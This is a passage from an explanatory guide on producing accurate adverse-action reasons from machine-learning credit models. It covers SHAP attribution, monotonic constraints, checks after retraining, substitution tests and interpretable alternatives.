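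The SHAP value of a ratio also doesn't show which of its two parts explains the result. Suppose an applicant earns $4,200 a month and pays $1,890 toward debts, a ratio of 45%, while the reference person has a ratio of 30%. The reference person could have the same payments and an income of $6,300, or the same income and payments of $1,260. The applicant's income is comparatively low in the first case and their payments are comparatively high in the second, but if the model uses only the ratio, the SHAP value is the same in both. The lender should name the ratio, since that is what the model scored, and can add which part stands out. FinRegLab reports that some lenders avoid such ratios because the two figures may come from different sources, which makes errors harder to correct.

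Some variables raise predicted risk at both high and low values. For example, models often rate people who barely use their credit as riskier than moderate users. "Credit utilization too high" would be false for an applicant whose low use raised their predicted risk. "Level of credit use" is accurate and lawful, but the applicant can't tell from it whether to use more or less credit. The lender can write one phrase for each direction, as long as it checks which one applies to each applicant.

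A broad reason such as "poor credit history" could refer to late payments, high utilization or a short file, so an applicant can't tell which entry to check. A very narrow reason such as "90-day delinquencies on mortgage loans" helps an applicant who never had one spot the error. But it may lead others to pay their mortgage at the expense of other debts, even if missing payments on those debts would hurt their score just as much. Some lenders therefore refer to recent delinquencies on credit accounts in general. A useful test is whether an applicant could tell from the wording that something in their file was wrong.

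Applicants can't do anything about some reasons. A bankruptcy stays on a credit report for years, and a short credit history takes time to grow. The lender still has to disclose these reasons if they are principal ones, and can't replace them with less important ones that the applicant could fix. Disclosing them is still useful, because someone who never went bankrupt would know to dispute the entry.

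### Limiting a variable to one direction

Good wording can't make up for a model that has learned an implausible relationship. McBurnett and colleagues trained a neural network on subprime car loans, and its credit score rose with the total amount past due. Their XGBoost model for personal loans gave some customers higher scores for having high loan payments relative to their income. With a model like the first, having less past due could lower an applicant's score, but a notice giving the amount past due as a reason for refusal would imply that the amount was too high. These examples come from a company promoting its own constrained model, so they don't show how common the problem is.

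A lender can prevent this with a monotonic constraint, which lets a variable affect risk in only one direction. For example, the training program can reject any tree in which predicted risk falls as late payments rise and everything else stays the same. If an applicant has more late payments than everyone in the reference group, revealing that number can't lower the predicted risk, so the SHAP value for late payments can't be negative. If the value is positive, the applicant has more late payments than at least some of the group. This gives the lender a sounder basis for citing "too many late payments" as a reason for refusal.

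In *What's the Price of Monotonicity?*, Koklev (2025) measured how much monotonicity constraints reduce AUC, using five public datasets and three boosting programs. Each constrained model used the same training and test data as its unconstrained counterpart. The reduction ranged from about zero to 2.9%. A 2.9% reduction would lower an AUC of 0.80 to about 0.78.

| Dataset | Variables constrained | Loss in AUC | Loss in AUC with directions reversed (XGBoost) |
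|---|---|---|---|
| LendingClub, about 1 million loans | 3 of 8 | 0 to 0.1% | 9.7% |
| 150,000 borrowers | 6 of 10 | 0.1 to 0.2% | 21.2% |
| Taiwanese credit cards, 30,000 accounts | 9 of 23 | 0.8 to 1.2% | 5.6% |

The highest loss was on a dataset of about 10,500 Polish companies, where Koklev constrained 41 of 64 variables and the Brier score was also about 13% worse. The result for the 150,000 borrowers is more encouraging for consumer lenders than the LendingClub result, because the constraints in that dataset covered more than half of the variables. In Nair and colleagues' simulation, a constrained neural network even did slightly better on new data than an unconstrained one, with an AUC of 0.797 against 0.787.

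The last column shows what happened when Koklev deliberately imposed the wrong directions. A lender should therefore constrain a variable only if there is a clear economic reason to and the data support it. Koklev advises leaving variables such as age unconstrained, since their effect is often U-shaped. The same applies to total credit if very low and very high amounts both signal risk. Forcing one direction would make the wording simpler but misjudge applicants at one end of the range.

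Constraints also affect what a lender can see after retraining. If the relationship between a constrained variable and default reverses, the retrained model can't reverse the variable's effect, so the variable's SHAP values will tend to shrink toward zero. When a constrained variable loses most of its importance, the lender can refit the model without that constraint to see whether the relationship has weakened or changed direction.

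## Checking a retrained model's reasons, and the limits of SHAP

Before using a retrained model to decide applications, the lender should check what reasons its refusal notices will give. It can run the old and retrained models on the same recent applications and generate all the notices each would have produced. In this run, each model's reference group consists of applicants just above that model's cutoff, as it will for live notices. A second run with the same reference group for both models shows how much of the difference in reasons comes from the change of model alone.

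The results might look like this for 1,000 invented applications:

| | Retrained model approves | Retrained model refuses |
|---|---|---|
| **Baseline approves** | 700 | 25 |
| **Baseline refuses** | 35 | 240 |

### Applicants whom both versions refuse

The lender can measure how often the first reason stays the same, and how often all four do, for the 240 applicants whom both versions refuse. The table shows five of these applicants.

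| Applicant | Baseline reasons, in order | Retrained reasons, in order | Same first reason? | Reasons in both lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Utilization, late payment, short file, inquiries | Utilization, late payment, short file, inquiries | Yes | 4 |
| B | Utilization, late payment, short file, inquiries | Late payment, utilization, short file, inquiries | No | 4 |
| C | Late payment, utilization, inquiries, income | Late payment, utilization, inquiries, short file | Yes | 3 |
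| D | Short file, inquiries, utilization, income | Short file, late payment, balances, income | Yes | 2 |
| E | Inquiries, short file, income, utilization | Late payment, short file, balances, utilization | No | 2 |

The first reason stayed the same for three of the five applicants (60%), and the set of four reasons stayed the same for two (40%). The lender needs both figures. Applicant B's first reason changed, although the notice would list the same four reasons. Applicant D kept the first reason, but two of the four reasons on the notice changed.

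The lists share three reasons on average, only slightly more than the 2.7 that two random lists of four would share, because this lender has just six reason codes. With 20 codes, random lists would share only 0.8. Identical sets are better evidence of agreement here, since chance would produce them for only one applicant in 15.

To allow for training noise, the lender needs the same figures for pairs of baseline refits. If two refits give the same four reasons for 45% of applicants, then 40% agreement after retraining is unremarkable. If the refits agree for 80%, the lender should read some of the files with the largest changes, such as applicant E's, and find out which variables caused those changes.

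### Applicants whose decision flips

The 25 people whom only the retrained model refuses will get notices, but the leading reason on each notice isn't necessarily what changed the decision. Suppose the lender refuses anyone whose probability of default is above 25%, which corresponds to log odds of −1.10.

| | Baseline | Retrained |
|---|---|---|
| Reference score | −2.00 | −2.00 |
| Utilization | +0.80 | +0.80 |
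| Recent inquiries | +0.05 | +0.25 |
| **Applicant's score** | **−1.15** | **−0.95** |
| Probability of default | 24% | 28% |
| Decision | Approve | Refuse |

The decision flipped because the retrained model gives more weight to inquiries, but utilization is still the main reason for the refusal. The notice explains why this model refused the applicant, so utilization belongs on it. The people deciding whether to release the model need to know about the extra weight on inquiries, and should ask whether the newer loans support it.

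If the applications are old enough, the lender also knows how many of these 25 people repaid, because the baseline approved them. It has no repayment record for the 35 people whom only the retrained model approves. Twenty-five loans give only a rough estimate of the default rate. If the true rate is 20%, chance alone could easily produce anywhere from two to nine defaults. Pooling several months of applications improves the estimate, provided those loans weren't in the retrained model's training data.

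### Reason codes and records

Counting how often each reason code appears is an easier check, and the lender can continue it after launch. FinRegLab reports that some banks monitor these frequencies for signs of trouble, while others rely on different signals. After launch, a shift in them could come from a marketing campaign that attracts different applicants, a change in credit policy or the model itself. In the test before launch, both versions score the same people, which rules out a change in applicants as the cause.

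Suppose utilization is the leading reason for 40% of refused applicants under the baseline and 30% under the retrained model, while late payments rise from 30% to 40% and the shares of other reasons stay the same. At least 10% of these applicants have a new leading reason, and the true share could be much higher because switches in opposite directions cancel out. Yet the population stability index for this shift is 0.058, below the usual warning level of 0.10. Comparing the distributions therefore can't replace comparing each applicant's reasons under the two models.

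Every variable in the retrained model needs a reason code before launch, and the lender's software can block the release if one is missing. A catch-all code such as "other credit factors" would pass that check but wouldn't be specific enough for a notice. The old codes also need review. For example, "too many recent inquiries" becomes false for some applicants if the retrained model has learned that having none is also risky. FinRegLab suggests simulating extreme cases and checking whether similar applicants get similar reasons.

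A lender that buys its model has to rely on the vendor to announce changes. FinRegLab advises banks to ask in advance how the vendor communicates updates and tests the reasons given for refusing credit, because the bank remains responsible for the notices.

For each notice, the lender should store:

- the applicant's inputs, score and cutoff
- the version of the model and of the code that prepares its inputs
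- the reference records, or an identifier for a saved group
- the SHAP values of all variables and groups, including those that didn't reach the notice
- the version of the mapping and the wording sent
- the versions of the software libraries

Saving only the code is risky because upgrades to open-source tools can make earlier outputs impossible to reproduce, as FinRegLab warns. The lender can test its records by regenerating a random sample of old notices and comparing them with the ones applicants received.

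### The substitution test

Agreement between two versions doesn't show that either gives accurate reasons. FinRegLab describes a test of whether the stated reasons affect the score as they should:

1. Score a sample of applicants and list the reasons for each one the model refuses.
2. Choose one reason from one applicant's list, such as card delinquencies.
3. Pick a real person at random from the best applicants.
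4. Copy that person's values for all the variables behind the reason into the refused applicant's file, and leave the rest of the file alone.
5. Rescore the file and recalculate the reasons. The score should improve, and the reason should drop down the list.
6. Repeat with other strong applicants, and record the average improvement with a confidence interval.
7. Do the same for the other reasons and for many more refused applicants.

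Copying the whole group from one real person keeps related values consistent. For example, if the group includes debt, income and the ratio between them, the ratio will still match the debt and income.

FinRegLab works through the test for the applicant in the previous section who had eight influential variables and four reasons.

| Reason | SHAP value before | SHAP value after replacing delinquencies |
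|---|---|---|
| Recent card delinquencies | 0.70 | 0 |
| Credit utilization | 0.20 | 0.23 |
| Unsecured balances | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| Recent bankruptcies | 0.10 | 0.11 |

The predicted risk falls and the delinquency reason disappears, so the reason passes the check. The other three values rise slightly. With a fixed reference group, those values would stay the same in a model that adds up separate effects, so the changes imply interactions between features.

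Passing these steps is fairly weak evidence that the listed reasons are the principal ones, because replacing almost any poor part of a file with a strong applicant's values will improve the score. FinRegLab therefore suggests making the same substitutions for reasons that ranked too low to appear in the notice. If the substitution for an omitted reason improves the score more than the substitution for a listed one, the lender has to find out why.

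The check may disagree with the notice because the two compare the applicant with different groups. On the scorecard in the previous section, the applicant lost 13 points for the late payment and 10 for utilization compared with people just above the cutoff. Compared with the best attainable score, the applicant lost 19 for the late payment and 35 for utilization. Substituting the best applicants' values would therefore make the notice's order look wrong, even though it was right for the group the notice used. The lender can avoid this false alarm by drawing the substitute values from that same group.

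Interactions can make a reason fail the test even with suitable substitutes. In the earlier example of one penalty for a late payment, a bankruptcy or both, suppose the penalty adds 2.0 to the log odds and high utilization adds 0.8. An applicant has all three problems, and the reference person has none. The SHAP values are 1.0 for the late payment, 1.0 for the bankruptcy and 0.8 for utilization. Replacing only the late payment or only the bankruptcy doesn't improve the score, because the other still triggers the full penalty. The two leading reasons therefore both fail when tested separately. Replacing both lowers the log odds by 2.0, which shows that they matter. FinRegLab acknowledges that the test doesn't give perfect ground truth, partly because a model can express higher risk through several variables at once.

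### Earlier tests of explanation tools

The substitution test grew out of *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness*, a study that FinRegLab conducted with two Stanford economists. Blattner and Spiess (2023) evaluated several open-source tools and tools from seven companies: Arthur, H2O.ai, Fiddler, RelationalAI, SolasAI, Stratyfy and Zest AI. The study first appeared in April 2022 and was updated in 2023.

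The researchers changed the variables that each tool had identified and measured how far and in which direction applicants' scores moved. Some tools reliably found the variables behind individual refusals, but others didn't. Zest AI, which sells credit models and had its own tool in the study, reports in *Model Explainability* (2025) that all the most accurate tools used a version of SHAP. Some other uses of Shapley's method did poorly, it says, as did LIME, which explains a complex model by fitting simple linear models to it. It also reports that the best tool was as accurate on complex models as on simple ones.

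These results support using SHAP to explain refusals, but they don't validate a particular lender's notices. As Zest AI points out, the study neither used actual underwriting models nor grouped variables into reasons. A lender still has to test its own reference group and its mapping from variables to reasons.

Zest AI published a test of one of its underwriting models in which it replaced refused applicants' values with values from approved borrowers. For people refused because of "recent delinquencies", replacing the values behind that reason improved their scores by 28% on average and moved the reason down 13 places in the ranking. Across eight reasons, average scores improved by 15% to 53%, and the reasons fell 5 to 16 places. The published table covers only reasons that the method had already selected, so it doesn't show whether the method had left out something more important.

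### When a refit needs fresh validation

According to FinRegLab, banks usually decide in advance which changes are significant enough to trigger more checks, such as a new use for the model or meaningful changes in its inputs. Banks often judge significance by the effect on the model's outputs. That could miss the applicant in the third section, whose score was the same before and after retraining but whose leading reason switched. Reason agreement should therefore be one of the triggers. A reasonable scale might be:

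| What changed | Checks before launch |
|---|---|
| Only the constant or calibration | Calibration, cutoff and flipped decisions |
| Newer loans, with reasons inside the noise band | Accuracy on later loans, flipped decisions and a sample of notices |
| Newer loans, with reasons outside the noise band | All of these, plus the tests for causes of change and the substitution test |
| New variables, settings or type of model | Full validation, with a new review of groups and reason codes |

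FinRegLab notes that banks usually work on the notices after approving the model, because this is more efficient. But testing the notices sometimes reveals a problem that requires changing the model, which can trigger another round of validation. The schedule should leave time for this.

FinRegLab's framework came out in April 2026 but relies on model risk guidance that the Federal Reserve and the OCC issued in 2011 and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) adopted in 2017. The three agencies replaced that guidance on April 17, 2026 (FDIC, *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance*, 2026), and the replacement is in force as of December 2026.

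Under the guidance the Federal Reserve published, validation generally takes place before a model's first use. A bank with an urgent business need may start using the model earlier, but it should then pay closer attention to the model's limitations, tell the people affected by them and consider controls such as limits on the model's use. The timing and extent of later validation depend partly on how often the model changes and by how much. The guidance doesn't specify whether a refit counts as a new model, so each bank has to decide.

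The agencies won't criticize a bank just for departing from the guidance, but they can act if poor model management leads to a violation of law. Inaccurate reasons in a notice can violate Regulation B even if the bank validated its model thoroughly. Nonbank lenders have the same duty to give accurate reasons, even though this guidance isn't addressed to them.

The guidance covers boosted trees but excludes generative AI. A bank that used a language model to word its notices would need its own controls for that step. In April, the OCC said the agencies planned to ask for information about banks' use of AI, including generative AI. According to PYMNTS's *State Regulators Give Banks an AI Exam Playbook as Federal Gap Persists* (2026), generative AI was still outside the federal guidance in September, while state regulators were explaining how their examiners may assess it.

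### A score is not a cause

A notice can pass all these checks and still explain little about why someone might default. Sudjianto and Burakov distinguish a variable's SHAP value from the evidence the variable provides about default. They measure that evidence by how much learning the variable's value changes the log odds of default when the rest of the file is already known. They could calculate the true change because they simulated the borrowers.

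Their applicant with a serious delinquency and 53% utilization shows how much the two can differ. When the applicant was compared with random near-passing applicants, revolving credit had a SHAP value of −0.07, because those people used just as much of their limits. But learning about the applicant's revolving credit raised the true log odds of default by 1.05, so it was a strong warning of default even though it didn't explain why the applicant scored worse than the reference group.

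A feature's SHAP value can also be larger than the evidence it adds to the rest of the file. Among all refused applicants, revolving credit had an average SHAP value of 0.42, but the evidence it added averaged 0.19. Late payments and inquiries already reflect some of the same financial stress.

Neither figure measures how paying off a card would change a borrower's chance of default. Suppose a borrower has high utilization because they lost their job and started living on credit. If a relative pays off the cards, the model's predicted risk falls, but the borrower still has no income. To estimate the effect of paying off debt on default, researchers would need an experiment or a study designed to separate the effect of debt from that of lost income.

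Similar accuracy doesn't guarantee the same reasons either. Sudjianto and Burakov's model had an AUC of 0.863 to 0.869, almost as high as the 0.865 to 0.870 they got from the true log odds. When they explained refusals with both, using the same reference records, the leading factor differed for about 7% of refused applicants. Changing how they chose the reference records had a larger effect, switching the leading factor for 32%.

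Two equally accurate models can therefore refuse the same person for different reasons. The lender can reply that a notice has to describe the model that made the decision, so both lists of reasons can be accurate. That answers the legal objection, but an applicant who is refused for utilization in March and for late payments in June may reasonably ask what changed. The lender can use the stored records to check whether a change in the applicant's credit file or in the model caused the difference.

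### What would win approval

Refused applicants often want to know what they would have to change to be approved. State, Ruggieri and Turini (2026), in *REASONX*, describe contrastive explanations, which answer this question with a similar file that gets a different decision. In simplified form, the search is

$$\min_{x'} d(x,x')\quad\text{subject to}\quad f(x')\le c$$

where $x$ is the applicant's file, $x'$ the changed file, $d$ the distance between them and $c$ the highest log odds that the lender accepts.

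The three-variable model from the earlier sections shows how this differs from SHAP. The applicant has high utilization, a late payment and a short file. Both the baseline and the retrained model give a default probability of 69%, which is above the 25% cutoff.

| Change to the file | Baseline | Retrained |
|---|---|---|
| Lower utilization | 31%, refuse | 38%, refuse |
| No late payment | 35%, refuse | 29%, refuse |
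| Lower utilization and a longer file | 23%, approve | 29%, refuse |
| No late payment and a longer file | 27%, refuse | 21%, approve |
| Lower utilization and no late payment | 17%, approve | 17%, approve |

Under the baseline model, the applicant could qualify by reducing utilization and waiting for their credit file to age, even with the late payment on record. If the lender retrained the model in the meantime, the retrained model would refuse the applicant again.

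Under the baseline, reducing utilization and lengthening the short file would lower the applicant's log odds by 2.0, more than the 1.9 by which the applicant missed the cutoff. The SHAP values for these features total only 1.7 (1.3 for utilization and 0.4 for the short file), which makes the two changes look insufficient. The total is lower because SHAP gives utilization only half of the 0.6 penalty for combining high utilization with a late payment, but reducing utilization removes the whole penalty.

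State and colleagues' software can search across several models and lets the user restrict the search, for example by leaving the late payment in place. It works on decision trees, so to use it on boosted trees, a lender would first have to build a single tree that imitates them, and the answers would be only as good as the imitation. For testing a few realistic changes, rescoring the file with the actual model is simpler and more accurate.

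### When tests of faithfulness disagree

Researchers call an explanation faithful if it accurately represents how the model behaves for a particular input. In a November 2026 paper, Shanklin and colleagues show that common measures of faithfulness can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders.

The earlier model with a shared penalty for late payments and bankruptcies illustrates this. Suppose the notice has room for only one reason, and the lender is choosing between the late payment and utilization. Comprehensiveness measures how far the predicted risk falls when the named factor is replaced, and sufficiency measures how much of the risk remains when all the other factors are replaced instead. The table adapts both measures to log odds.

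| Reason named | Fall when this factor is replaced | Amount remaining when only this factor is kept |
|---|---|---|
| Late payment | 0 | 2.0 |
| Utilization | 0.8 | 0.8 |

Utilization ranks higher on comprehensiveness, while the late payment ranks higher on sufficiency. The late payment failed the substitution test because that test resembles comprehensiveness. A third measure, infidelity, measures how well the explanation's numbers predict the change in score when someone alters the file.

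Shanklin and colleagues break eight such measures into three choices: which altered files to examine, which model responses count in the explanation's favor, and how to combine the results. They argue that requiring accuracy doesn't settle these choices by itself, because a list of reasons can mean that the refusal depended on those factors or that those factors were enough to cause it. The right measure depends on what the explanation is for.

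For refusal notices, they applied this approach to Nair and colleagues' procedure at Wells Fargo. They looked at the question a notice answers, its purposes and the rules on its content. All three supported a reference near the cutoff, but neither these considerations nor Regulation B settles whether a notice should divide joint effects as SHAP does or favor the problems most worth correcting.

A lender can therefore defend a ranking by SHAP values, but it can't claim that accuracy alone requires one. The official commentary allows more than one method, so the lender needs a documented reason for its choice. It should also avoid changing the method and the model at the same time, because it would then be harder to tell which change had altered the reasons.

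Zest AI goes further and calls Shapley's mathematics "the only defensible way" to explain machine learning models. The company has a commercial interest in this claim because its products use Shapley-based explanations. It also rejects the charge that SHAP merely approximates a model. That defense is fair for TreeSHAP's arithmetic, but it doesn't settle which choices to make when applying the method.

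### Directly readable models

Some lenders avoid part of the problem by using models that people can read directly, such as scorecards, small decision trees or models that add up one curve per variable. The path an applicant follows through a small tree is already an explanation, as State and colleagues note, but a large tree loses this advantage.

Zest AI objects that even simple underwriting models use a few dozen variables, many of them ratios, and that lenders need computers to extract reasons from these models too. It adds that a large weight means little if applicants hardly differ on the variable. These points are fair, and the scorecard in the first section had only six variables.

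Its claim that readable models almost always give up significant accuracy is less convincing. In the comparison described in the first section, two kinds of logistic regression performed about as well as constrained XGBoost. Schwartz and colleagues' ten-column additive model roughly matched a full XGBoost model on LendingClub loans. Zest AI says that lenders switching to more accurate models have often approved Black and Hispanic applicants at a 40% higher rate, with no rise in default risk. Such a gain would be a strong argument for a complex model, but the figure comes from the company's own work with clients, so a lender should test for the gain on its own applicants.

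Additive models remove some of the difficulties with SHAP and leave others in place:

| Difficulty | With an additive model |
|---|---|
| Dividing interactions among variables | Disappears, because there are no interactions |
| Testing the model on unrealistic combinations | No longer affects the explanation |
| Finding a change that would win approval | Easier, because the points for each change add up |
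| Choosing a reference group | Remains |
| Correlated variables trading places after retraining | Remains |
| Mistaking a predictor for a cause | Remains |

The applicant with 575 points, for example, needed another 25. Reducing utilization far enough would have been sufficient, because the applicant could regain up to 35 points there but only 19 on the late payment. No search is needed to see this. But the leading reason still switched between Poretschkin's two scorecards, even though anyone could read both.

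FinRegLab reports that banks generally propose a more complex model only when it predicts better, and that some require a traditional model for comparison. This comparison is worth repeating at each retraining, because the gain from complexity may have shrunk. If a readable model predicts later loans about as well, the lender should prefer it. If the complex model is clearly better, the lender has to decide whether the gain justifies the extra work of checking its reasons.
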